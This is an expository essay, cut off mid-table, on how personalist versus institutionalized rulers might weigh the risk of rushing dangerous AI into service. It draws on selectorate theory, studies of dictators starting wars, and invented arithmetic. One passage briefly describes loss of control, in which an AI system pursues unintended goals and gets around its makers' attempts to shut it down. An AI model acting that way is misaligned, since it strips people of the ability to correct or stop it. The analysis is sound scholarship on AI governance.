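# Personalist and institutionalized rulers: incentives and appetite for risk with dangerous AI

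## Personalist and institutionalized rule, and the choice a ruler faces over AI

Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no body of insiders can reliably restrain or remove him. Under institutionalized rule, a party, junta, cabinet, legislature or electorate can restrain or replace the leader by known means. Political scientists use the distinction to explain why some dictatorships start more wars, grow more slowly or collapse more often than others. It matters for artificial intelligence because governments now have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for a lead in the technology. A leader whom nobody can overrule may accept more danger than one who answers to a party or to voters, or he may accept less, depending on what he personally stands to gain and lose.

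### Where the line runs

Both dictatorships and democracies can be personalist or institutionalized. One-man rule was the norm for most of history, from the pharaohs to the czars, according to *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the twentieth century, dictatorships run by groups emerged as well. Senior party men governed Laos, Vietnam and post-Mao China, and juntas of officers governed Argentina, Brazil and Nigeria.

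Some of these governments were as repressive as any, so how harshly a regime treats its subjects is a poor guide to how far insiders can restrain its leader. In *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper on dictatorship and economic growth, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) give the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as examples of "hard" autocracies that were fairly institutionalized. Ordinary people had no say in either country, but the politburo, the small committee at the top of a communist party, could check the man who chaired it. They contrast these cases with Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, which mixed democratic and autocratic features but concentrated power in one man.

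An elected leader can also become a personalist dictator while in office. Vladimir Putin won the Russian presidency in 2000 and then, by CNAS's account, dismantled the checks on his power from the legislature, the courts, the regional governments and civil society, one after another. He put loyalists in the key posts, and no alternative to him remained even within his own regime. Erdoğan is harder to classify. CNAS counts his Turkey among the newer dictatorships with personalist symptoms, but Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo interviewed for Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, says that nobody can yet call him a dictator because he has continued to hold elections. The label matters less for a decision about a dangerous technology than whether anyone in Ankara could still overrule him.

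Personalism is a matter of degree in a working democracy. If a leader founded the party he governs with, its legislators owe him their seats and will hesitate to vote against him. Knutsen likens the role of Donald Trump's friends in decisions to the habits of personalist regimes, but he also expects American elections to continue and points to the free press and civil society as counterweights. A president in that position is less constrained than his predecessors and may control his cabinet, but he still faces judges, a legislature and elections in which voters can remove him.

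Personalist rulers are still at risk of losing power. Knutsen says that coups and uprisings threaten them more than they threaten juntas or one-party states, and that when such a ruler dies or falls, his whole regime is more likely than not to collapse too. His subordinates can conspire against him at the risk of their lives, but they have no procedure for removing him, such as a vote.

### How scholars measure personalism

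Scholars cannot directly observe how much power a dictator's colleagues have over him, so they infer it from outward signs. In the 1990s the American political scientist Barbara Geddes began classifying regimes with lists of yes-or-no questions that researchers can answer from histories and country studies. Some questions concern the leader's personal power, and others the role of a ruling party or the army. A regime goes into the class whose questions get the most yeses, or counts as a hybrid if it scores high on more than one list. Geddes, Wright and Frantz published a data set of this kind in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). It sorts 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 into personalist, military, dominant-party and monarchic ones.

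Such a label describes the regime, not the ruler, which is a serious drawback here. The People's Republic of China counts as one regime from 1949 onward, so Mao at the height of his power gets the same label as the committee that governed after him.

Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), turned eight of the questions into an index of personalism. Four concern political office: whether high posts depend on the leader's favor, whether he picks the members of the politburo or its equivalent, whether specialists regard that body as a rubber stamp, and whether his successor or heir comes from his own family, clan or ethnic group. The other four concern the military and security services: whether he personally controls the security services, whether he has upset the normal military hierarchy or raised troops loyal to himself, whether he has killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers,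 and whether he shuts the officer corps out of most decisions. The score is the share of yes answers, and a cutoff of one half separates leaders whom insiders can check from those they cannot. A leader with three yeses and a leader with five therefore fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, though their answers may differ on only two questions.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz later produced scores that change from year to year, so they can show whether a ruler such as Putin becomes more personalist between his first year and his tenth. As Blattman and colleagues describe it, the method starts from signs of the ruler's hold on the security forces, his relation to the ruling party and the role of the army. It combines them using the kind of statistical model used to score tests, treating each sign, like a test answer, as imperfect evidence of one hidden trait, in this case personalism.

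CNAS reports that, on Geddes's classification, the personalist share of autocracies rose from 23 percent in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010. The number of personalist rulers may not have grown in the same proportion, because many communist parties and juntas lost power after 1988, and the personalist share can grow when other kinds of autocracy disappear.

The data behind those percentages end in 2010, and later claims are less precise. Knutsen says that personalist dictatorships have become more common. Blattman and colleagues put the current number at "a few dozen", depending on the measure. V-Dem's 2025 annual survey of democracy, cited by Science Norway, counts 91 autocracies. If two in five were personalist, there would be about 36. The figures are compatible, although their compilers define autocracy differently.

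The gap after 2010 matters most for China. Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, so these data miss his entire rule, including his purges. Knutsen now classes China as personalist outright. Blattman and colleagues are a little more guarded. They write that Xi and Putin have both systematically removed institutional checks, and that Russia's institutions were weaker than China's to begin with. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, so where these two governments fall on the scale matters more for the AI question than any average over ninety autocracies.

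Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of personalism and found that most correlate only weakly with one another. The six are Geddes's categories, the yearly scores, a measure of power consolidation (how many posts the ruler holds, whether his relatives hold office, and how free he is of party and army), an index of constraints on the executive, an index of presidential power, and a count of the branches of government that can veto a policy. Correlations between them run from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are near 0.2, whereas correlations between measures of autocracy run from 0.73 to 0.92. All six classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as a personalist dictatorship, give or take a few years at the start and end. Their classifications differ for China under Mao and for Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs.

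The choice of measure also affects the estimated link between personalist rule and growth. By the measure of power consolidation, yearly growth between 1961 and 2010 averaged 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. After Blattman and colleagues adjusted for differences between countries and years and for each country's earlier income, institutionalized autocracies still grew about as fast as democracies on every measure. The personalist shortfall, roughly one percent of national income in the first year after a change of regime, was statistically significant on two of the six measures and absent on the yearly scores of Geddes and her colleagues.

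That is decent evidence that the distinction is real, since a well-organized one-party state's growth looks more like a democracy's than like that of Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire. It is also a reason to check whose list of personalist rulers any finding about them relies on. For the choice over AI, the most relevant signs are probably those in Weeks's index, because they concern who could punish the leader. The number of formal veto points in a constitution is less relevant, because dictators often ignore constitutions.

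### The choice itself

A ruler takes an AI gamble by putting an advanced AI system into service sooner to gain an advantage, despite a known chance of disaster. For example, the ruler might tell the companies or ministries building the system to skip their safety tests. The main disaster at issue is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. This could happen without malice if the system worked toward something its makers did not intend and was capable enough to get around their attempts to shut it down.

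A small piece of arithmetic shows what the ruler has to weigh. It is an illustration with invented numbers and no estimate of real odds. Racing ahead adds a chance *p* of an advantage worth *G* to the ruler, and it adds a chance *d* of a disaster that costs him *L*. He races if

*pG* > *dL*.

If *p* = 0.2, *G* = 10, *d* = 0.05 and *L* = 100, the ruler's expected gain from racing is 2 and his expected loss is 5, so he waits. If only 30 of that loss falls on him, and the rest falls on people whose suffering doesn't affect him, his expected loss drops to 1.5 and he races, even though the technology and the odds are the same. He switches from waiting to racing when his own share of the loss falls below 40. For the same expected gain, a ruler who bears the full loss will accept an added chance of disaster of up to 2 percent, while one who bears 30 will accept nearly 7 percent.

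Both chances in the inequality measure only what the ruler's choice adds to what would happen anyway. If a foreign rival is going to build the same system regardless, holding back removes only part of the danger, so *d* is smaller than it looks. *G* and *L* are the ruler's own valuations, which include his office, safety, fortune and place in history, and whatever he feels for his people. A ruler who enjoys a gamble will in effect put *G* higher than a cautious one would.

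Blattman and colleagues, writing about war, note that unconstrained autocrats arguably bear fewer of its losses and may collect more of its benefits. If the same holds for AI, personalist rule both lowers *L* and raises *G*. Institutions can partly reverse the drop in *L*. If the party can depose and jail the ruler after a disaster, and he counts that as a further loss of 20, his *L* rises from 30 to 50 and his expected loss rises to 2.5. He then waits, even though he cares no more about the public than he did before.

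The threat works only if a party survives the disaster to carry it out. A party would survive an AI failure that wrecked a power grid or a financial system, but not one that killed everybody. A failure that killed everybody would also kill the ruler, which weakens but does not defeat the argument that he can leave the harm to others. He would lose his own life, as each citizen would, but the other deaths count in his *L* only to the extent that he cares about them or that somebody can hold him accountable for the risk beforehand.

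The inequality also does not determine in advance which kind of ruler will take more risk. A ruler who regards the state as his property and expects to keep it for life may have more to lose from a catastrophe than a president with two years left in office. In that case the personalist has the larger *L* and should be more careful. But he acts on his estimate of the odds, which may be wrong. If he would bear the full loss of 100 but his advisers have told him that *d* is 0.01, he expects a loss of 1 and goes ahead. The mechanisms discussed below, including fear of prison, old age, a flattering staff and a politburo with the votes to depose him, each change one of these quantities or the ruler's belief about it.

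No dataset covers rulers' risky decisions about AI, because these decisions are too few and too recent for anyone to have coded who pushed ahead, who held back and who could have stopped them. The argument therefore relies on analogy with older decisions, above all those about wars and nuclear weapons, for which there are records of many rulers over many decades. Those records are at least good enough to show differences among dictatorships, as Weeks found in their tendency to start conflicts.

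The analogy with war is imperfect in important ways. A ruler orders an invasion, but private companies do much of the work on AI, so his role may be to allow it or ignore it. Generals can count the enemy's divisions, although they still make mistakes, whereas nobody has a tested way to estimate *d* for a system that does not yet exist. Rulers have also often survived wars in which they sent others to die. There is less historical evidence about dangers that rulers could not shelter from, and the nearest precedent for those is nuclear weapons.

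## How many supporters a ruler must satisfy, and who pays for safety

The arithmetic above included only the ruler's own gains and losses. He must also satisfy the supporters who keep him in office, and they have gains and losses of their own. Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to work out how the number of those supporters affects what a government does. Its main statement is *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003). This section follows the more compact mathematics in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002).

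The theory reduces a political system to two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal or practical role in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy that is the electorate, and in many autocracies it is the people whose military rank or party membership lets them hope to help install or remove a leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the supporters a leader must keep to stay in office.

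A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, which only they receive, such as monopolies, bribes and contracts. He can also provide public goods, which reach everyone, such as national security or the rule of law. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend on either. Safety from a catastrophe that would strike the whole country is a public good, because he can't reserve it for his supporters.

### Why a small coalition stays loyal

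In each round of the model, the leader has a budget, R. He picks W supporters and offers them a package of private and public goods. A challenger then picks his own coalition and makes a rival offer. To win, he must gather W supporters, including at least one he lures away whom the leader can't spare. The challenger would rather win office with an empty treasury than lose, so he offers to spend all of R.

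The challenger can't make a believable promise about later rounds. Everyone in the selectorate has some affinity with each politician, such as friendship or shared ideology, but nobody learns whom the challenger really favors until he is in power. He then keeps the W people closest to him and drops the others, who may include some of those who put him there. A supporter thinking of defecting doesn't know where he will rank. With W places and S equally likely candidates, the supporter's chance of a lasting place is W/S.

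The leader can therefore pay his supporters less than the challenger offers and still hold them. How much less depends on W/S and on how much supporters care about the future. Suppose that the leader hands out only private goods, that supporters value these in proportion to their amount, and that each supporter values next round's reward at a fraction δ of this round's. The model's condition for holding the last wavering supporter then reduces to

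*m* = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S),

where *m* is what the leader must spend.

In an invented case with R = 1,000 and δ = 0.9, a strongman needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 officers and party bosses, so W/S is 0.01. He must spend about 101 a round, or about 10 for each supporter. A challenger offers each of them 100. A supporter who accepts gets the 100 once, then has a 1 in 100 chance of getting 10 a round from the new ruler. If he stays, he gets 10 a round for good. The two options are worth about the same, so he stays. The head of a junta also needs 10 supporters, but from only 20 officers. A defector therefore has an even chance of a place in the next coalition, and the head of the junta must spend about 182 a round to keep his supporters from defecting.

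Both men have small coalitions, but the strongman keeps almost 900 of his 1,000 and the head of the junta about 820. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders can use such a surplus to buy loyalty in a crisis, although their model has no crises and the incumbent always stays in office. If they are right, a personalist ruler is better placed than the head of a junta to stay in power after a disaster he caused, as long as it spares his treasury and his supporters. He can also spend the surplus on an AI program that none of his supporters asked for, or on making that program safe. The theory doesn't determine which he would choose, because it doesn't cover what rulers want beyond office and money.

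### Who wants to pay for a safety measure

The other half of the theory concerns the mix of public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, he can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. Each added supporter raises the cost of private goods but not of public goods, so public goods make up a larger share of spending as W, the number of supporters he needs, grows.

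The same reasoning applies to safety. In another example with invented numbers, a safety measure costs 20 and reduces the chance of a disaster by 0.01. The money comes out of the supporters' private rewards, so each supporter gives up 2 if W = 10 and 0.02 if W = 1,000. If each supporter would lose 50 in the disaster, the measure is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to each of them, so only the larger coalition wants it. If each would lose 500, the measure is worth 5 to each, and both coalitions want it.

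In general, if a measure costs *c* and cuts the chance of disaster by *q*, and the disaster would cost each supporter ℓ, the coalition wants the measure when

*q*ℓ > *c*/W.

This condition does not depend on the country's population. In a country of a million people who would each lose 50, the measure would prevent an expected loss of 500,000 at a cost of 20, but a coalition of ten would still reject it.

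The theory predicts that small coalitions will neglect disasters their members can escape much more than disasters that would kill them too. A month-long blackout caused by an AI failure would mostly be the first kind, since ministers and generals have backup power, while losing control of an AI system that then killed everybody would be the second. Supporters respond to the harm they expect to suffer, so ten men who wrongly believe that a bunker will protect them will behave as if they could escape.

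The prediction about lethal disasters is weaker than it may look. In the illustration, the ten supporters want the measure only if each stands to lose more than 200, while the thousand want it once each stands to lose more than 2. This hundredfold difference stays the same however terrible the disaster is. If the measure costs 2,000 instead of 20, the ten must each expect to lose more than 20,000, and the thousand more than 200. Slowing down an AI program could be this expensive, since the supporters of a ruler who hoped to dominate his rivals would give up a share of the winnings. A small coalition whose members value their own lives very highly will still pay for cheap precautions, but it will refuse some expensive ones that a large coalition would accept.

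A strongman with a large surplus could also pay for the measure himself without asking his supporters. He would do so if his own loss in a disaster, *L*, exceeded 2,000, because 0.01 × 2,000 equals the cost of 20. The more of the surplus he can keep, the more the decision depends on his own fears rather than his supporters'.

### Evidence from natural disasters

Earthquakes and floods offer a way to check the prediction. Governments can't control whether an earthquake strikes, but their building codes, warning systems and rescue services affect how many people die.

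Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied yearly deaths from disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. This is consistent with selectorate theory, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that competent civil servants save lives and democracies happen to have more of them.

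Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, examined whether disaster deaths hurt leaders politically, a question Kahn's comparison leaves out. In systems with large coalitions, a disaster itself had little effect on protests or on the leader's hold on office, but if many people died, there were more protests and the leader was less likely to stay in office. In systems with small coalitions, a disaster brought more protests and shortened the leader's time in office, but the number of deaths made little difference. They argue that many more people die in disasters under small-coalition governments because leaders foresee these consequences.

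Ahlerup, an economist at the University of Gothenburg, describes their results for democracies a little differently, saying that more disasters are associated with longer tenure for leaders. Under both descriptions, small-coalition rulers suffer politically when disasters happen, while large-coalition rulers suffer when people die.

A small-coalition ruler apparently has little political reason to reduce the number of victims of an AI disaster. But he does have reason to fear the disaster itself, and he can help prevent it. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so earthquake death tolls can't show how much he would spend on prevention. He might take some care to avoid an AI accident and then do very little for the people hurt by one.

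Quiroz Flores (2015) came closer to testing whether the elite's own exposure matters. He counted sea-level stations, which monitor ocean hazards from the coast, and treated their number as a lower bound on a country's protection. Leaders with large coalitions installed more stations than leaders with small ones. Leaders of every kind installed more if the capital was close to the coast, where a wave or storm surge could reach the ruling coalition.

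This is the most useful of the disaster findings here because it concerns the same difference as that between losses of 50 and 500 in the illustration. Its weakness is that a coastal capital is usually a large city, so the stations may protect a large population or a valuable port as well as the ministers. Sea-level stations are also cheap, so the finding supports the claim that exposed elites buy cheap protection but leaves open whether they would give up something as valuable as a lead in a new technology.

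### The dispute over the statistics

*The Logic of Political Survival* contains a much wider set of tests, covering economic growth, literacy, health, corruption and war. Larger coalitions were associated with better outcomes on almost every measure. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that many of these findings came from a statistical mistake.

Coalition size (W) and democracy are closely correlated, at about 0.8 in the data from *The Logic of Political Survival*, so estimating the effect of coalition size requires separating it from everything else about democracy. The usual way is to put both variables into one regression, which estimates the effect of each from the variation they don't share. *The Logic of Political Survival* instead predicts each country's democracy score from W and the size of the selectorate (S), and then controls only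 for the part of the score they don't explain. This gives W the credit for all the variation it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out altogether.

Clarke and Stone then reran the regressions with the actual control variables. For government spending, the coefficient on W, the size of the coalition, changed from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions went with less spending rather than more. Of 70 coefficients, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The mistake had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book credited the largest coalitions with almost 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this was more than four times too high, which leaves about 3.4 years at most. They add that the theory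 could still be right and the problem could be the data, since the book's measure of W takes only five values and its measure of S only three.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal. Their paper, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. Their new tests dropped the faulty step and controlled for the elements of democracy not already included in W, their measure of coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

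The two sides reached opposite results largely because they controlled for different things. If needing a broad coalition is a big part of democracy, then controlling for democracy as a whole removes some of the effect being tested. With a narrower control, some of the effect attributed to W may come from free competition for office or from political rights. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained skeptical after the retest because W as measured is so hard to distinguish from both. Their skepticism seems fair. The retest makes it more likely that something about broad coalitions improves public services, but it doesn't establish that the number of supporters is the cause.

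The loyalty half of the theory has even less support from these data. Clarke and Stone report a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S in the book's measures, so no regression using them could separate the effect of having few supporters from the effect of having supporters who are easy to replace. With these measures, it would be nearly impossible to distinguish the strongman from the head of the junta in the example above, who have the same W but a very different W/S.

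*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) deals with some of this by building an index from indicators collected by V-Dem, the project behind the annual survey of democracy. The paper compares the index with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide, using statistical tests of which model fits the data better. The index generally did best, both across all regimes and among non-democracies alone. The result for non-democracies matters more for comparing dictators, because the index could otherwise just be measuring democracy. A better fit doesn't prove that coalition size causes the differences in what governments provide, and the measure comes from two of the theory's inventors.

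### Size, composition and the power to act together

Gallagher and Hanson also raise an objection that better data would not remove. They argue that the theory implies every communist state should look like North Korea, with a tiny elite, heavy repression and little improvement in ordinary people's lives. China and Vietnam instead combined one-party rule with fast growth and large falls in poverty. Earlier, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew very fast while a narrow elite dominated politics.

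Gallagher and Hanson trace the model's failure to two assumptions. The first is that people outside the selectorate can work less if taxes are too high but can't revolt, so the ruler has no political reason to provide for them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolts in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In that version, a threatened leader may buy off potential rebels with public goods or cut those that would help them organize, such as free assembly, depending partly on where his revenue comes from. The second assumption, which Gallagher and Hanson say the revised model keeps, is that schools and clinics belong in the same category as political freedoms. A leader in the model therefore can't expand services while suppressing freedoms, even though the Chinese and Vietnamese leaders did roughly that.

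The same combination is possible with AI safety. A ruler who fears unrest could require tests of AI systems that might cause a visible public disaster, and also forbid journalists to write about the failures. Because his aim would be to keep the public quiet, he might neglect dangers that the public hadn't heard of.

The second assumption is that all supporters want the same things, so only their number matters. In reality, a coalition of ten could include owners of AI companies, who gain from speed, or consist of security chiefs who fear any system they can't switch off. The illustration gave all ten supporters the same costs and losses, but if five of them own data centers, delay costs those five far more than 2 each. In a policy brief on regime survival, V-Dem similarly says that the diversity of a regime's supporters matters as well as their number.

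In a 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson add that W and S may mean little where no working institution governs succession. In a country that changes rulers by coup, the size of the coalition a leader needs can depend on which troops are near the palace at the time. They conclude that the theory is "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule."

The theory is particularly poor at distinguishing personalist from institutionalized dictators. A politburo and a strongman may both need only a handful of supporters, which under the theory means both should provide few public goods. Yet Blattman and colleagues list poor provision of public goods, along with low private investment and conflict, among the likely causes of slower growth under personalist rulers. The theory could still hold if institutionalized autocrats need more supporters than they appear to.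 Another possible explanation is that a politburo's members can act together against the leader, while a strongman's supporters cannot.

*Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a paper on elites in non-democracies, takes the second view and reverses the theory's prediction. It argues that a dictator is constrained only if he shares power with a few people, because large groups have trouble coordinating around conflicting interests. On this view, a dictator who adds fifty more generals to his circle has to pay more people but faces less of a threat from them. Both arguments can be right, since the first concerns what supporters want and the second concerns whether they can make the ruler provide it. Ten insiders who would die in an AI catastrophe have a strong reason to demand caution, but they can get it only if they can meet and agree without one of them informing on the rest.

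### Whether anyone knows which system is safest

So far, the argument suggests that large coalitions provide more safety. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons dispute that democracies can be relied on to minimize existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. John Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also want to avoid extinction, and that nobody knows which political system does this best. Nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to compare how different governments handle it, so the best available evidence is indirect and concerns how well each system makes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.

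By that standard, they argue, democracies have serious faults. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study difficult subjects or to question beliefs that their friends share. Politicians respond to what voters believe, and elections also push them toward quick, visible benefits. They cite AI whose values differ from those of its makers as one example of a risk too complex for most voters.

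This exposes a gap in the coalition illustration, which assumed that all supporters know what the measure does. Each of the thousand supporters gains only 0.48 from it and has almost no influence over the decision. Few will bother to find out that it cuts the chance of disaster by 0.01, and if they believe it does nothing, they won't pay even 0.02 for it. A member of the coalition of ten who would lose 500 in the disaster gains 3 from the measure, and he is one of only ten people whose views matter. He has much more reason to learn the facts, and can probably get a briefing from the engineers. A small, exposed coalition might thus be better informed than a large one about the danger they both face.

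Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that democracy is worse than any alternative, and the alternatives they have in mind include untried systems. They accept that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's non-democracies, but doubt that democratic institutions are the best explanation. Their definition of existential catastrophe also covers permanent, universal oppression, so a ruler who used AI to make his power permanent and worldwide would cause one even if the technology worked exactly as he intended.

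Their argument weakens the inference from a large W to safety, because a large coalition will pay for protection only against dangers it has heard of and believes in. But it gives little reason to expect a strongman to handle AI more wisely than an electorate, since the ten insiders have the advantage only while somebody dares to tell them the truth.

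## Rulers whom insiders cannot punish, and the wars they start

The record of international conflict is the largest test of whether it matters that insiders can act against a ruler. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, and at greater length in her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks asks which dictators are most likely to start conflicts with other states. She argues that this depends on whether insiders can punish the leader, what those insiders think of using force, and what sort of person comes to power when insiders cannot punish the leader.

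### Who can punish the leader, and what they want

A leader loses office over a failed invasion only if somebody can remove him. Voters can do so in a democracy, and the elite audience can in a party state or junta. This audience consists of the senior party members or officers with the power to punish the leader for a failed policy. A personalist ruler faces no such audience, so he risks less by starting a war, and his *L* in the earlier inequality is smaller.

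Insiders who can punish a leader may themselves favor using force. Weeks argues that military training makes officers more likely than civilians to see the status quo as threatening and to think force necessary and effective. The head of a junta answers to such officers, while the head of a civilian party answers to officials who are more skeptical of war. She therefore expects machines (civilian regimes whose insiders can punish the leader) to start the fewest conflicts and juntas to start more. She expects bosses and strongmen (civilian and military rulers whom insiders cannot punish) to start the most.

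Weeks expects little difference between bosses and strongmen, because the climb to unchecked power already favors violent and ambitious men, whether or not they have served in the military. An invented example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose 1,000 men hold senior posts and half of them would risk their lives for sole power. Winning it takes three plots, each with an even chance of success, and failure means prison or death. About 62 of the 500 risk-takers succeed in all three, and none of the cautious men try. Every unchecked ruler is then a risk-taker who has won three dangerous bets in a row. He may well credit his skill, and would then also underestimate the chance *d* that his next bet ends in disaster.

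The selection for risk-takers is weaker among rulers who inherited their position, or who won an election and later removed the checks on their power, as Putin did. Such rulers may have needed patience and ruthlessness more than a willingness to risk their lives.

### The record from 1946 to 1999

Weeks tested these predictions on directed pairs of states, which distinguish the state that started a dispute from its target. Iraq and Iran, for example, appear twice for every year, once for what Iraq did to Iran and once for what Iran did to Iraq. The outcome is whether the first state in the pair started a dispute by threatening or using force against the second. Her full cross-sectional model, which compares different pairs with one another, has 766,272 observations from 1946 to 1999.

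The model gives each type of regime a coefficient relative to democracies, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives a ratio of odds. Bosses had a coefficient of 0.649, so their odds of starting a dispute were about 1.9 times those of democracies. The odds were about 2.3 times those of democracies for strongmen (0.832), 1.7 times for juntas (0.515) and 0.6 times for machines (−0.459). If a democracy would start a dispute with a certain neighbor in one year out of 100, a boss in its place would start one in about two.

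The ranking fits the theory, but personalist rulers may tend to govern countries with bad neighbors. Weeks also ran a model with fixed effects, which compares each pair of countries only with itself at other times. This controls for anything about the pair that stays the same, such as distance, a shared border or an old hatred. For example, it measures whether Argentina became more aggressive toward Chile when Argentina's regime changed, not whether Argentina was more aggressive than Mexico.

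In that model, the extra odds for bosses relative to democracies fall from about 90 percent to about 40 percent (coefficient 0.321). For strongmen, they fall from 130 percent to 33 percent (coefficient 0.287), and the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Machines no longer differ from democracies. Much of the original gap may reflect where personalist rulers govern.

The smaller, fixed-effects figures are more relevant to AI, because we need to know how much more risk a given country, such as China or Russia, takes when its leader escapes his colleagues' control. Comparing Iraq with Denmark is little help with that. But the fixed-effects figures may be too low, because pairs of countries that never had a dispute add no information to such a model, and errors in dating a change of regime can shrink the measured difference.

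Fixed effects also don't control for anything that changes along with the regime, such as a revolution. Scholars broadly agree that countries become more likely to fight their neighbors after a revolution, and most have looked for the reason in the international system. Colgan and Weeks, in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), argue that part of the reason is domestic, because revolutions change a country's political structure and some end in personalist rule. If they are right, controlling for revolutions also removes some of the effect of personalism. But a revolution may also lead to war by frightening the neighbors and bringing a violent man to power, even if his freedom from colleagues adds nothing to the risk.

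The yearly personalism scores should help to separate these possibilities. Joseph Wright, who helped create them, has since estimated three yearly dimensions of dictatorship: party dominance, military rule and personalism. He used the start of conflicts as one example of how the personalism measure can be applied. Because the three dimensions are measured separately, a researcher can test whether a country became more aggressive as its ruler gained personal power, even if the ruling party stayed in place throughout.

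Dating the changes more accurately doesn't settle which caused the other. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil war is a temporary shock that changes what a dictator's colleagues want and can do, which lets him take power from them. That argument is about civil wars, but if confrontations abroad give rulers the same opportunity, some of the link between personalism and international disputes exists because disputes make rulers more personalist.

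### Losing a war and staying in office

Few disputes become wars, so the evidence on wars is thinner. In her book, Weeks reports that personalist rulers lost a larger share of the wars they started than leaders who answered to an audience, and were less likely to lose office after a defeat. Both findings fit her account of why such rulers fight.

Saddam Hussein of Iraq, a boss in Weeks's terms, invaded Iran in 1980 and fought for eight years without lasting gain. He invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost that war within months, and remained in power until a foreign army removed him in 2003. Leopoldo Galtieri, who headed Argentina's junta, lost the Falkland Islands to Britain in June 1982 and was out of office within days. His fellow officers could punish him and did, but the prospect had not stopped him from invading. They had supported the invasion, and elites who can punish a ruler give little protection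 against a risky war that they favor themselves.

The likelihood of war also depends on who the opponent is. Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002), in *Dictatorial Peace?*, looked for an authoritarian version of the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. They found that no two personalist dictators had gone to war with each other since 1945, and neither had two military regimes. Yet such pairs were no less likely to have militarized disputes than pairs of mixed regimes. Wars are rare, and any one combination of regimes has few chances to fight one, so their absence could easily be luck. Or personalist rulers may threaten each other freely and back down before the danger becomes serious.

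In this early work, party regimes appear more peaceful than other dictatorships. Peceny and Beer (2003), in *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, found that single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes against personalist regimes. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, more cautiously describe single-party regimes overall as "somewhat more peaceful" than other autocracies. All three papers draw on Geddes's classification, so they do not independently confirm one another.

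### Soldiers, or hostile neighbors

Lai and Slater (2006) argue that a dictatorship's aggressiveness depends on whether it rests on the army or on a ruling party, not on how free the dictator is from colleagues. A party helps a regime control society and hold its elite together. Military rulers usually lack one, so they are less secure and more inclined to start a conflict abroad to rally support at home. If so, strongmen and juntas should be the most aggressive, and bosses should be about as peaceful as machines. Weeks replies that the domestic crises that might tempt a leader into such a war are too rare to explain a regime's general behavior.

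Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, offers a third explanation, with the cause outside the regime. A country whose neighbors claim its land builds a large army, and a large army with money, autonomy and prestige is well placed to take over the government. The same country is likely to have more armed disputes whoever governs it. Military rule and conflict would then occur together even if officers were no more aggressive than civilians.

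Kim first checked whether territorial threats are associated with military rule. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival, depending on how he measured rivalry. Rivalries over other matters made no clear difference, and territorial rivalry had no systematic link with other types of autocracy. He then repeated the test of who starts disputes, using 849,862 yearly observations of directed pairs of countries from 1946 to 2000.

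The table converts his coefficients into odds relative to democracies. The first column does not control for rivalries. The second controls for both rivalries that leaders perceived and those identified from repeated disputes. The third also uses random effects, which allow each pair its own underlying rate of conflict but still rely partly on comparisons between pairs.

| Type of regime | Kim: no rivalries | All rivalries | All rivalries and pair effects |
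|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
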